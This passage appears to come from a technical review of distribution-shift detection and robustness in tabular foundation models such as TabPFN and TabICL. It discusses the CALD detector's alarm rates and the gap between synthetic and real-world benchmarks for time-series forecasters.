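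ROC-AUC is also a poor measure for the credit task. If only the share of borrowers who repay changes, the model's predicted probabilities become wrong, but it still ranks borrowers as well as before, so the ROC-AUC stays the same. A drop in ROC-AUC therefore reflects chance or some other difference between the groups.

Loza and colleagues find no advantage in robustness from pretraining on real tables. This comparison is unreliable because they count one model, TabFM, as trained on real data but also describe its training data as synthetic.

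### Detecting harmful shift

A warning is most useful before anyone knows the correct labels. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes CALD, a detector for this situation. It needs a small set of familiar rows with known labels, called the anchor set, and a batch of new, unlabeled rows.

CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model, its decoder, to keep predicting the anchor labels correctly while changing its predictions on the new batch. If the batch resembles the anchor rows, these goals conflict and the anchor error stays high. If the batch is very different, the decoder can change its predictions there without disturbing those on the anchor rows, so the anchor error falls, and CALD treats a low anchor error as the alarm signal.

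CALD repeats the procedure on 50 batches of familiar rows to determine what counts as low. It raises an alarm if the new batch gives a lower anchor error than about 95% of them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that unshifted data then triggers an alarm at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%, of the time. The proof requires settings chosen in advance, but they chose the learning rate for their main results using known shifted data, so the guarantee does not cover those results. They report that a fixed learning rate works about as well on average.

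The main test covered 14 datasets and two models, TabPFN and TabICL, with batches of 128 rows. Nguyen and colleagues called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. Seven shifts were harmful and seven were benign, with accuracy changes ranging from a gain of 9.4 points to a loss of 83.5. A good detector flags only the harmful shifts. The table shows the published rates for CALD and three of the 15 competing methods, averaged over each group of seven shifts.

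| Detector | Correct alarms, harmful shifts | Correct silence, benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Low confidence in the predicted class | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on the model's gradients | 76% | 64% |
| D-MMD, a test for any change in the inputs | 94% | 17% |

On TabICL, CALD has the best balance, but its lead over a simple confidence check comes entirely from fewer false alarms. On TabPFN, it does no better than GradOrth at catching harmful shifts and raises more false alarms. Even its better version raises a false alarm on more than two in five batches with a benign shift.

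False alarms are hard to avoid without labels. A shift does harm when it moves more rows into the region where the model makes mistakes, but the detector responds to movement anywhere. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the anchor error falls, their main claim, only for very large shifts. The proof's condition failed on all ten datasets where they estimated it. But they also measured the predicted conflict between the two goals directly, and found the expected pattern on nine of the ten.

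CALD does not cover changes in the relation between inputs and labels. If the same kind of borrower starts to default more often, the inputs look the same as before, so checking them alone cannot reveal the change. In symbolic regression, the problem data include the outputs, so a user can see when an old formula no longer fits.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested retraining as a remedy, using a version of TabPFN that its developers had pretrained on synthetic tables that change over time. On shifted data, it averaged 1.4 points worse than the standard model, and 2.2 points worse on the harmful shifts. Several of these datasets contain features extracted from images, and their shifts are very different from the gradual drift in its pretraining, so the result mainly shows that training for one kind of shift may not help with another.

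### From synthetic sweeps to real data

A sweep best predicts a real change when both apply the same operation to the data. For example, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every input by 100, as a scaling sweep can. Moving to another hospital or region may change the ranges, the correlations between columns, the noise and the underlying relationship at once, and no single profile describes that combination.

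Time-series models can perform well on synthetic data and poorly on real data. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) tested three pretrained forecasters on artificial sine waves and on two years of daily electricity use in one home. Two of them, TiReX and TimesFM, followed simple waves closely, but all three forecast the household data poorly. The error sizes can't be compared between the two tests because the series have different units.

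The ranking of the models carried over better. When predicting 128 time steps, TiReX and TimesFM beat TimeGPT on every synthetic dataset and on the household data, where the mean absolute errors were 3.78 for TiReX, 4.63 for TimesFM and 6.91 for TimeGPT. A synthetic test may therefore be more useful for choosing a model than for predicting how well it will perform, though three models and one home are too few to establish a rule.

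Karaouli and colleagues favor small specialized models when the data are unfamiliar. On the household data, SAMFormer, which has 49,500 parameters and no pretraining, had an error of 4.28. TimesFM, which has over 500 million parameters, had an error of 4.49 after further training on the same data. But TiReX had a lower error than both, 3.78, at the same input and forecast lengths and without further training. If the test periods match, these results do not show that the small model is better than pretrained models in general.

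A user of symbolic regression can make synthetic tests more realistic by taking the inputs from past projects, computing new outputs from known formulas, and adding noise like that of the instruments. The inputs keep their real ranges, gaps and correlations, and the user still knows the correct answers. If the chosen formulas resemble the laws the user hopes to find, the recovery rate on this test estimates expected success without separate weights for each perturbation.
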